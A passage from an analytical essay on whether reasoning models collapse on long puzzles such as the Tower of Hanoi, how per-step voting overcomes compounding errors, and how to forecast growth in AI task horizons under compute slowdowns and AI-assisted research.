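The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Each had 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and a simulator checked every move. On all four puzzles, accuracy fell to about zero beyond a certain size. For the Tower of Hanoi, this was around eight disks. The models' chains of thought grew longer as the puzzles grew, then began to shrink near the point of collapse, even though the models mostly had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi or Checkers Jumping barely helped. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". The proofs about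 one forward pass can't explain the collapse, because these models write out their working.

### A puzzle with no solution

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible. More than five pairs cannot cross with a boat that holds three, but the study tested six or more pairs and counted every attempt as a failure.

Shojaee and colleagues dropped those sizes in the revised version of their paper. They replied that accuracy had mostly collapsed by three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in only 11 crossings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first illegal move in that puzzle as early as the fourth crossing. So the impossible puzzles had unfairly added some zero scores, but accuracy still collapsed without them.

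That collapse did not recur in another model. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) ran Gemini 2.5 Pro ten times on each of a range of solvable puzzles. The model had little trouble when the boat held two, which makes the puzzle solvable only up to three pairs. It did worst with five pairs and a boat for three, the largest solvable puzzle for that boat. With a boat for four, it reliably solved puzzles of up to 100 pairs.

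The 100-pair result is weak evidence of planning ability. Two pairs can cross and one pair can bring the boat back, repeating this until everyone is across after 197 crossings. That takes accuracy but hardly any planning, whereas the puzzle with five pairs and a three-person boat has very few workable routes. The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of difficulty, and a graph of accuracy against it can't show where planning ability ends.

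### Output length and scoring

Lawsen also argued that the Tower of Hanoi answers were too long. At about 10 tokens per move, a full list takes the following space:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for one list |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

The models could write at most 64,000 tokens, which is too few to list the moves for a 13-disk Tower of Hanoi. Shojaee and colleagues removed all sizes above 12 disks from the revised version. Even 12 may be too many, because the instructions asked for the complete list of moves in both the chain of thought and the answer, and writing it twice takes about 82,000 tokens.

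At eight disks, two lists take only about 5,100 tokens, so the allowance doesn't explain a collapse there. In an earlier version of his comment, Lawsen put the limit at six or seven disks by assuming that models write out the whole list again at every step. After correcting this, he acknowledged that the collapse comes well before the token limit and suggested that models choose to stop early. One model had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

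The position of the errors suggests that stopping early does not fully explain the failures. If a model merely stopped early, the moves it did list should be correct, but in the eight-disk puzzle the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also tested the explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. The model still failed consistently on puzzles with about eight or more disks.

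The simulator marked each list as all right or all wrong, so a list with one bad move in 255 scored the same as a list of random moves. That is fair for a claim about solving the whole puzzle, but it hides how reliable each move was. The Blocks World instructions were more questionable because they asked for the shortest solution, which is NP-hard to find, while the simulator accepted any valid one, so a model that followed the instructions was attempting a harder task than the one being marked.

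### More attempts and tools

A model that fails all 25 attempts could still have a true success rate of up to 11%, so more attempts might have helped. Shojaee and colleagues checked this by counting how often a model solved a puzzle at least once within a given token budget. On the largest puzzles, the models failed at every budget tested. Nearer the threshold, repeated attempts mattered. DeepSeek-R1 failed at eight disks when it always chose the most probable token, but succeeded 18.2% of the time with random sampling. At that rate, 25 attempts would include at least one success 99% of the time. At nine disks, it failed with both methods.

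Tools change the result far more. Lawsen asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. The models nearly always got it right in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials to measure the success rate precisely. Shojaee and colleagues object that such programs are probably in the training data, and say they wanted to test reasoning without outside help. That aim is legitimate, but it limits their conclusion to models without tools.

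Newer models show the same contrast. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) reports that frontier models still collapse on deep enough problems without tools, and that letting them run code largely prevents the collapse.

### How small errors compound

A model that almost never makes a mistake can still fail a long task. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of completing s steps without an error is p^s. With 99.99% accuracy per step, the chance of completing 10,000 steps is 0.9999^10,000, or 37%. With 99.9% accuracy, it is about 0.005%.

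If a model is equally reliable on every move, each extra disk in the Tower of Hanoi roughly squares its success rate, because the number of moves roughly doubles. A model that solves seven disks 80% of the time would solve eight 64% of the time, nine 41%, ten 17% and eleven 3%. A graph of these figures looks like a collapse, although the model's reliability per move stays the same.

Real errors don't follow this formula exactly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, almost every time. With an average of one error every 45 moves, it would have succeeded only half the time.

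Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also found that the independent-error formula fits poorly. They gave three reasoning models a simple rule for each Tower of Hanoi move, shuffled the disks' labels so that a memorised solution wouldn't help, and asked for the first c moves. Accuracy still collapsed as c grew. They suggest that a model pays slight attention to irrelevant tokens, and that these small errors build up until they tip it into a wrong token. Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate r and the number q of directions in which the model can go wrong. For q = 2 it simplifies to

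accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (r·c²))

The table compares the two formulas when both give 50% at 100 moves.

| Moves | Independent errors | Accumulating errors |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 84% | 100% |
| 50 | 71% | 94% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 25% | 16% |
| 400 | 6% | 4% |

When errors accumulate, scores stay near perfect for a long stretch and then fall steeply, so a sharp collapse doesn't show that a model has stopped reasoning. A formula based on accumulating errors fitted most of the eight tasks that Raju and Netrapalli tested, using about 200,000 prompts. It didn't fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on ordinary addition at all until they told the model which method to use. A version in which errors accumulate more slowly fits about as well, so the good fit doesn't establish how the errors arise.

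Changing the prompt provides more practical evidence. When Raju and Netrapalli had Gemini 2.5 Flash label each digit with its place in the number before multiplying, it became more accurate than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro with an ordinary prompt. If changing the notation shifts the point at which accuracy collapses, that point can't be a fixed limit of the model.

### Voting on every step

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) made compounding errors manageable by correcting them at every move. Their system makes separate calls to the model for each move and supplies only the current position, the previous move and the rule to follow. It collects answers until one is k votes ahead of every other, then goes on to the next move.

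A small change in k has a large effect. Suppose each vote is right with probability p and all wrong votes agree, which is the worst case.

1. Any sequence of votes that puts the right answer k ahead has a mirror image, with every vote reversed, that puts the wrong answer k ahead.
2. The first sequence contains k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p / (1 − p))^k times as likely as its mirror image.
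3. The odds that the right answer wins are therefore (p / (1 − p))^k to 1.
4. Over s steps, the chance of making no error is

success = [1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k]^(−s)

With 1% error per vote, the odds for a single vote are 99 to 1. A lead of three raises them to 99³, or about 970,000 to 1. The 20-disk Tower of Hanoi takes 1,048,575 moves, which gives these results:

| Lead required | Chance of a wrong move | Success on the whole puzzle | Average votes per move |
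|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | About 10^−4577 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | About 10^−46 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 34% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.1 |

Voting uses about four times as many calls and raises the chance of success from effectively zero to nearly 100%. Without voting, even a 50% chance of finishing would require an error rate of one in 1.5 million.

Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before answering. Its error rate was on the order of one in 1,000. At that rate, the formula gives a 99.9% chance of success with a lead of three. The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

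### What the million-step system was given

Meyerson and colleagues divided the puzzle into single moves and included the complete strategy in every prompt, so the model didn't have to work out how to solve it. The strategy was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the last move hadn't involved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that left it in place. The surrounding program also discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because these often came from confused reasoning.

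The formula assumes that each vote is more likely to be right than wrong and that errors are at most weakly correlated. In a trial on 10,000 moves, two separate runs never made an error on the same move. In the full run, however, one move needed 18 votes before the right answer won.

If a model gets a particular move wrong most of the time, voting makes the error more likely. When each vote has a 40% chance of being right, voting until one move leads by three votes picks the right move 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of ten picks it only 2% of the time.

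In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found moves like this in Checkers Jumping. They also supplied the strategy and asked for one move at a time. The table gives the success rates of OpenAI's o4-mini by the number of checkers of each colour.

| Method | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer per move | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| Voting on each move | 76% | 16% | 0% |
| Voting with lookahead | 100% | 56% | 76% |

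The model made almost no errors on most moves, but on a few it was wrong more than half the time, so adding votes only confirmed the mistake. It often chose the right move but left out a checker when copying a long row of the same colour. In the lookahead method, disagreement among the first votes triggers a second round. The model then writes longer answers that each cover eight moves, some starting from the previous position, and the system votes on what they give for the current move. With 13 checkers, this used nearly five times as many tokens as ordinary voting.

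The hard moves also differed from model to model, so the puzzle alone doesn't explain why they were hard. Pushkin and Abbé suggest that numbering the checkers could reduce the copying errors, but they didn't test this.

### Which claim fell

The million-step result refutes the claim that a system built from language models can't carry out thousands of dependent steps without an error. It doesn't refute the original observation, which was about models that had to write the whole solution in one response. It also provides no evidence that a model can find a strategy for an unfamiliar puzzle.

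Meyerson and colleagues began to address that second problem by letting GPT-4.1-mini decide how to split up multiplications. With enough votes, it got every five-digit product right and 95% of six-digit ones. But many textbooks explain long multiplication, so this result is weak evidence about tasks that nobody has explained.

Evidence on planning in newer models is mixed. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 and 3.0 Pro succeed on Blocks World problems and that their reasoning lengthens in proportion to the plan. But on the Tower of Hanoi, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro used fewer tokens per request once the puzzle became too hard for it, much as Shojaee and colleagues had seen in other models. The same model can therefore use more tokens on longer problems it can solve and fewer on problems it can't.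 *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that performance collapses sharply on the Tower of Hanoi and other puzzles, and attributes this to models losing track of the puzzle's state. The models tested include Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Shojaee and colleagues also studied.

The question about further training is still open. DeepSeek-R1 is a version of DeepSeek-V3 with additional reinforcement learning, and the reasoning models in the Apple study collapsed later than their ordinary counterparts. But they also wrote much longer chains of thought, so the comparison can't separate the effect of training from the effect of longer reasoning. None of these studies trained a model on the puzzles. This is a serious gap in any argument that the collapse is fundamental, because GPT-2 Small went from 0% to 99% on nine-digit multiplication after a change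 of training method.

### How many failures count as evidence

Any kind of elicitation can fail in one version and work in another. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues split the Tower of Hanoi into short stretches, but the model still failed at eight disks. They also had two copies of the model solve it together in a dialogue, and the pair struggled from four disks and often repeated cycles of legal moves. Meyerson and colleagues split the puzzle up too, but they supplied the strategy and chose every move by vote, and they solved 20 disks with a weaker model. The first two experiments alone would have suggested that decomposition doesn't help. Similarly, changing only the harness moved GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by 37 points.

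The number of failures needed to suggest a limit depends on how likely each attempt was to succeed if the task is within reach. Suppose there is initially a 50% chance that the task is within reach, and that if it is, each kind of elicitation would reveal the ability half the time. One failure lowers the chance to 1 in 3, two lower it to 1 in 5, and four lower it to 1 in 17, or about 6%. If each kind would reveal the ability only a fifth of the time, it takes 13 failures to bring the chance below 6%. This calculation assumes the failures are independent. Ten rewordings of the same prompt are likely to fail for the same reason, so they should count as little more than one failure.

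Testers also need to try only the kinds of elicitation that the claim covers. To show that a bare model can't solve a puzzle in one response, they should vary the prompt and the notation, allow enough tokens, repeat the attempt, and train the model on similar puzzles. They can leave out tools and voting. If the claim is about every system that uses the model, they need to make a serious attempt with tools, with decomposition and error correction, and with combinations of these, because one method can work where others fail, as the lookahead method did after decomposition and voting had failed.

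Even a long list of failures can't prove an upper bound, because testers can try only the methods they have thought of. Before November 2025, someone could have listed many failed attempts at long Tower of Hanoi puzzles, none of which used a vote on every move. The only argument in this dispute that also covers untried methods is about River Crossing with more than five pairs and a three-person boat, which has no solution.

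## Combining both kinds of evidence in one estimate

To combine both kinds of evidence, an analyst takes the lower bound from demonstrations and the upper bound from an argument that covers every method in the stated range. The analyst reports the gap between the bounds, then uses trends in computing power and algorithms to judge how fast systems might cross it.

The gap between the lower and upper bounds is sometimes narrow. Morris and colleagues showed that small models can store about 3.6 bits of random text per parameter, and a 16-bit parameter can't hold more than 16 bits, so the bounds differ by a factor of 4.4. For most useful work, though, nobody knows of any upper bound. On METR's software tasks, Claude Mythos Preview has an 80% time horizon of about four hours of skilled human work. No known theorem limits a system with written working, tools and files to tasks of a particular length,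 and people finish software projects that take years. The combined estimate is therefore at least four hours, with no known upper bound.

As Kwa and colleagues point out, an infinite horizon would mean only that a system can finish tasks no matter how long they take people, not that its ability is unlimited.

The lower bound should be reduced to allow for measurement error. For Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon, Lee reports an interval that starts at five hours, which is a safer figure than the central estimate of 12 hours.

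Some targets have no demonstrations. For these, Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) proposes defining a technology concretely, stating what the AI systems can do and how many there are, and estimating the time or resources they would need to develop it. Epoch AI knows of only one public example, in which Damon Binder designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour and found that it could double in size in a matter of weeks. A design like this is weaker evidence than a demonstration, because the designer may overlook a step that turns out to be hard.

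### Horizon growth under slower compute

Suppose that horizons grow 8x a year while training compute grows 5x and algorithms become 3x as efficient. If compute growth then falls to 1.5x a year, the calculation is:

1. Growth of 8x is three doublings a year, so the horizon doubles every four months.
2. Effective compute grows 5 × 3 = 15x a year, or 3.91 doublings.
3. Each doubling of effective compute therefore brings 3 / 3.91 = 0.77 horizon doublings.
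4. After the slowdown, effective compute grows 1.5 × 3 = 4.5x a year, or 2.17 doublings.
5. That gives 2.17 × 0.77 = 1.67 horizon doublings a year, or one about every seven months.

The 1.5x figure comes from a bottleneck described in 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*. Only one company, ASML, makes the most advanced lithography machines that chip factories need. Even at full capacity, it might supply only enough to raise chip production by 20% a year from 2029. If chips also become 30% more efficient each year, computing power grows by roughly half annually. 80,000 Hours expects that progress that previously took two years would then take three to five, and the calculation above gives 3.6 years.

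Local opposition to data centres could also slow compute growth. It stopped at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026).

The calculation assumes that each doubling of effective compute brings the same number of horizon doublings at every length. Nguyen and Fithian's analysis gives a reason to doubt this, because it finds that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. A rate fitted partly to that range will be too high for ranges where difficulty rises faster.

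It also assumes that algorithms keep improving 3x a year regardless of how much compute is available. This is doubtful because researchers test new algorithms by running experiments, which need chips. The table shows how much the answer depends on this assumption.

| What happens to algorithms when compute growth falls to 1.5x | Horizon doubling time |
|---|---|
| They keep improving 3x a year | 7 months |
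| They keep improving 6x a year | 6 months |
| Their progress depends on compute and on the number of researchers | 12 months |
| Their progress depends on compute alone | 16 months |

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives the 6x rate for modern models. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates as high as 60x, which would make the doubling time five months. If algorithms improve faster on their own, compute accounts for a smaller share of progress, and a compute slowdown matters less.

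### When algorithms depend on compute

The last two rows of the table use the model of Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. Their main argument has three steps:

1. The horizon grows as a fixed power of effective compute.
2. Algorithms improve through experiments, and each improvement is harder to find than the last. The yearly number of doublings in algorithmic efficiency therefore settles at a fixed multiple of the yearly number of doublings in experimental compute.
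3. If compute for training and compute for experiments grow at the same rate, the horizon's growth is proportional to compute growth.

Growth of 5x a year is 2.32 doublings, and growth of 1.5x is 0.58, a quarter as many. Under this model the horizon also grows a quarter as fast, so its doubling time rises from four months to 16. The result doesn't depend on how fast algorithms were improving before, which is useful because estimates of that rate vary widely.

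The 12-month figure comes from a version that adds human researchers. It uses an estimate that researchers account for about two-thirds of the input to algorithmic progress, and assumes their number keeps growing 1.6x a year.

Whitfill and colleagues tested the first step on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, which each have models of several sizes trained with much the same algorithms. They mostly inferred the horizons from benchmark scores. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation in horizon within each family and benchmark, or 95% after they corrected for how efficiently developers had divided compute between model size and data. But they tested only two families, and the curve levelled off somewhat at the top.

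They then applied the model to OpenAI's projection of its own spending, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. A one-month horizon at 50% success arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, it arrives seven years later than under a simple extrapolation. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the remaining progress falls in the slow period. If the levelling-off is real, the delays are longer, and even a one-week horizon arrives seven years late instead of two.

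Whitfill and colleagues found 0.45 horizon doublings per doubling of effective compute, compared with 0.77 in the worked case. At 0.45, horizon growth of 8x a year would require algorithms to improve almost 20x a year instead of 3x. So either algorithms have improved much faster than 3x a year since 2024, or newer training methods have made each doubling of effective compute extend the horizon further, and the data don't show which.

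### Putting dates on the gap

The choice of starting point can matter as much as the growth rate. Suppose the target is for a system to complete software tasks that take a work-month, about 167 hours, with 80% success. Reaching it from METR's early-2026 figure of four hours takes 5.4 doublings. At four months per doubling, a system would reach the target around the start of 2028, before the assumed slowdown begins. 80,000 Hours also arrives at 2028 by extrapolating the trend.

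But on actual research work inside OpenAI, Naam estimates an 80% horizon of only about 16 minutes. Starting from there in October 2026:

1. Going from 16 minutes to 167 hours takes 9.3 doublings.
2. At four months each, they take 37 months, until November 2029.
3. If compute growth falls to 1.5x in January 2029, about 6.8 doublings come before the slowdown and 2.5 after it.
4. The remaining doublings end in mid-2030 if each takes seven months, in mid-2031 at 12 months, and in spring 2032 at 16 months.

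The estimates therefore run from 2028 to 2032, although all of them use the same growth rate until 2029. Even the later dates may be too early for real work, because Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than METR's trend between June and October.

Estimates of more distant dates depend more on the growth rate than on the starting point. If every measured horizon is twice as long as it should be, the target date moves later by one doubling time, but if the doubling time is twice as long, the whole wait doubles. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, by a member of the team behind the metric, advises against extending the trend much past one work-month. Beyond that, AI systems may speed up AI research, or a shortage of compute may slow it down.

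### When AI speeds up its own development

Whitfill and colleagues assume that computing power always limits AI research and labour never does. This rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve algorithms faster and faster without more hardware. Recent evidence from Anthropic gives some reason to doubt the assumption.

METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that scores on the company's capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's best guess that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the speed-up.

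Readers can't check much of this, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Naam also cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, in which increased spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. METR's statement is also about training compute, whereas experimental compute drives algorithmic progress in the Whitfill model, so the finding doesn't clearly refute that model.

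If AI assistance doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, the 3x a year in the worked case would become 9x. Even with compute growing only 1.5x a year, the horizon would then double about every four months, as it did before the slowdown. This assumes that the AI researchers can make progress with few additional chips for experiments, but METR studied Anthropic while its computing power was still growing quickly.

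The speed-up may also be narrow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers it plausible that AI agents are good at the algorithmic progress that benchmarks capture but worse at major breakthroughs, such as efficient learning in new environments. If so, a rising index would be a poor guide to when those breakthroughs will come.

### How forecasts from existing systems turned out

Both approaches have a track record, but it consists mostly of examples chosen to make a point. Erdil collects several cases in which people predicted AI's future from what it could do at the time.

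In their influential 2013 study of which jobs computers could take over, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne assumed that a programmer would have to write rules for every contingency. Most software did work that way then, but they treated a limit of that method as a limit of every method. Within a decade the assumption had failed, because neural networks had learned tasks for which nobody could write the rules.

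Erdil's second case is a table of what AI systems could and couldn't do, which the AI researcher Andrew Ng published in 2016. The table omits question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming and mathematics. These omissions are weaker evidence of a bad forecast, since Ng was describing the systems of the time, but they do show how little one can predict about AI abilities ten years later from a list of present ones.

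The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. Erdil sets out the calculation:

1. Language models could automate about 20% of tasks, weighted by wages.
2. Automation would be cost-effective for 23% of those, a share borrowed from a study of computer vision. That leaves 4.6% of all tasks.
3. Automation saves 30% of labour costs, and labour is half of the total cost, so the saving is 15%.
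4. 4.6% × 15% = 0.7%.

Erdil considers this reasonable for a technology that amounts to better language models, but he objects to the first step, which holds the list of tasks fixed for a decade. If AI could do 60% of tasks and automation paid off for 70% of those, the same calculation would give about 6%. The ten years are not over, so Acemoglu's figure could still turn out right. If that happened because firms adopted AI slowly, it would not show that AI had reached a limit.

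Erdil's examples all err towards caution, but extrapolation can also overshoot. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario AI 2027 in April 2025 and later estimated that progress has gone at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. But Naam calculates that the scenario overestimates the length of real research tasks that AI can do by a factor of more than 100. The assessments differ because the group uses a mix of measures, while Naam looks only at work inside AI companies.

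Forecasters who take AI progress seriously have also been too cautious. The 80,000 Hours article predicted in August 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. By September 2026, a model had solved almost all of the benchmark's hardest tier. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a research speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year, while METR estimated about 2x. However, METR's range starts at 1.3x, so Greenblatt may have been only slightly wrong.

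### How forecasts from resources turned out

In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved limits on neural networks with a single trained layer. The simplest example is a unit that receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, multiplies them by weights w₁ and w₂, and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold t. It can't compute "exactly one input is 1":

1. With both inputs at 0, the output must be 0, so t is at least 0.
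2. With only one input at 1, the output must be 1, so w₁ and w₂ must each exceed t.
3. Then w₁ + w₂ exceeds 2t, which is at least t. So the unit also outputs 1 when both inputs are 1, which is wrong.

The proof is correct, so no training method can make a single-layer perceptron compute XOR. A network with a second layer can compute it. One unit detects that at least one input is 1, another detects that both are, and a third outputs 1 if the first is on and the second is off. Minsky and Papert suspected that adding layers would not produce useful results, but they offered this as a judgment, without proof. Many people nevertheless treated the book as a verdict on neural networks in general, mistakenly applying a sound upper bound to systems it did not cover.

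Resource reasoning has also been used to predict when AI will reach human level. In 1999 Ray Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs about 10^16 operations a second and, using Moore's law, predicted human-level AI in 2029. That date is still ahead, and several current forecasts are close to it. But Moravec had earlier used much the same method with an estimate of 10^13 and predicted 2010, which was too early. A thousandfold increase in computer speed takes ten doublings, or about 20 years at one doubling every two years, so the difference in brain estimates could account for nearly all of the 19 years between the two predictions. Even if Kurzweil's date turns out right, that will be only modest evidence for the method.

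Cotra's more careful model seems to have erred in the other direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that updated versions of such compute-based models give central estimates around 2030 instead of 2040. It also warns that these models assume a link between brain-equivalent compute and general intelligence without demonstrating it.

Resource arguments look better when they claim only that something is possible. Epoch AI gives two examples from spaceflight. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket first reached space. Arthur C. Clarke described a worldwide network of communication satellites about 19 years before one existed. Neither man had to predict when anyone would build the technology, which is much harder. Epoch AI acknowledges that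 it selected these cases and that including failures might make the record look much worse.

Nobody has compiled a fair sample of either kind of forecast, so these cases can't show which approach is right more often. They do suggest checking whether a proposed ceiling assumes that every method shares a feature of one method, since this was the usual mistake behind ceilings that turned out too low. They also suggest checking whether a predicted date depends heavily on a single uncertain input, which often made past predictions too early or too late.

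### Why experts disagree now

Much of the current disagreement comes from the evidence that each side trusts.

In 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the resource-based claim that even a vastly more powerful language model would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because no text explains this. 80,000 Hours reports that within months GPT-3.5 could answer questions about this example with some consistency, and that GPT-4 could do so easily. The argument failed because a model can infer facts that no text states. The correct answers don't show that a language model could guide a robot's hand, which is closer to the ability LeCun had in mind. By 2025 he expected human-level AI within "several years", so his doubts are now more about the method than the date.

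Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, gives more weight to failures. He has argued for decades that neural networks generalise poorly to cases unlike their training data. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* reports that he dismissed AI 2027 as a work of fiction. The failures he points to are real, but each is a failure of a particular system. His criticism of AI 2027 is easier to defend, because a detailed story about the future can be wrong even if AI has no upper limit near human level.

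The AI Futures Project forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. It puts most weight on trends inside AI companies, and its preferred method extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimates that the current speed-up is 2x and the level needed is 20x. He expects the excess over 1x to double every five months, so it would grow from 1 to 19 in 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If the current speed-up were only 1.04x, which he treats as roughly a lower bound, reaching 20x would take 44 months.

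The group finds it encouraging that two other methods, based on time horizons and on company revenue, give similar dates. But the three methods are not independent, because they all use the same model of effective compute and the same people chose the parameters. The group's dates have also moved both later and earlier. Antena 3 describes a shift from 2027 to the early 2030s, while AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group shortened its forecasts again after METR's study of Anthropic. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction but gives fully automated AI research in 2027 less than a 50% chance, lower than the group's figure.

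The *International AI Safety Report 2026* relies on published measurements, including a finding that AI completes well-specified 30-minute software tasks about 80% of the time and that this task length has doubled every seven months. A forecast based on these figures will predict slower progress than one based on the four-month trend or Anthropic's internal results. Malcolm Murray, who co-wrote the report, told The Guardian that AI would need many more practical skills to cope with the complexity of the real world. He questions whether benchmark results carry over to other work, so a longer horizon on METR's tasks would do little to resolve his doubt.

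The Forecasting Research Institute collects probabilities from experts and from forecasters with good records. The median from such a panel combines estimates from people who trust different evidence, so it doesn't show which evidence determined the result. Asking forecasters about a model's inputs is more informative. In a joint analysis with the institute, Hadshar compared forecasters' estimates with the inputs to Cotra's compute-based model, so readers can see whether people differ about spending, chips, algorithms or the amount of compute required.

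If compute growth slows around 2029 while horizons keep doubling every four to seven months, algorithms don't depend on compute as closely as Whitfill and colleagues assume. A doubling time of a year or more would support their model. Company records like OpenAI's could help show much sooner whether success on marked tasks carries over to ordinary work, provided that more companies publish them and count successes in the same way.
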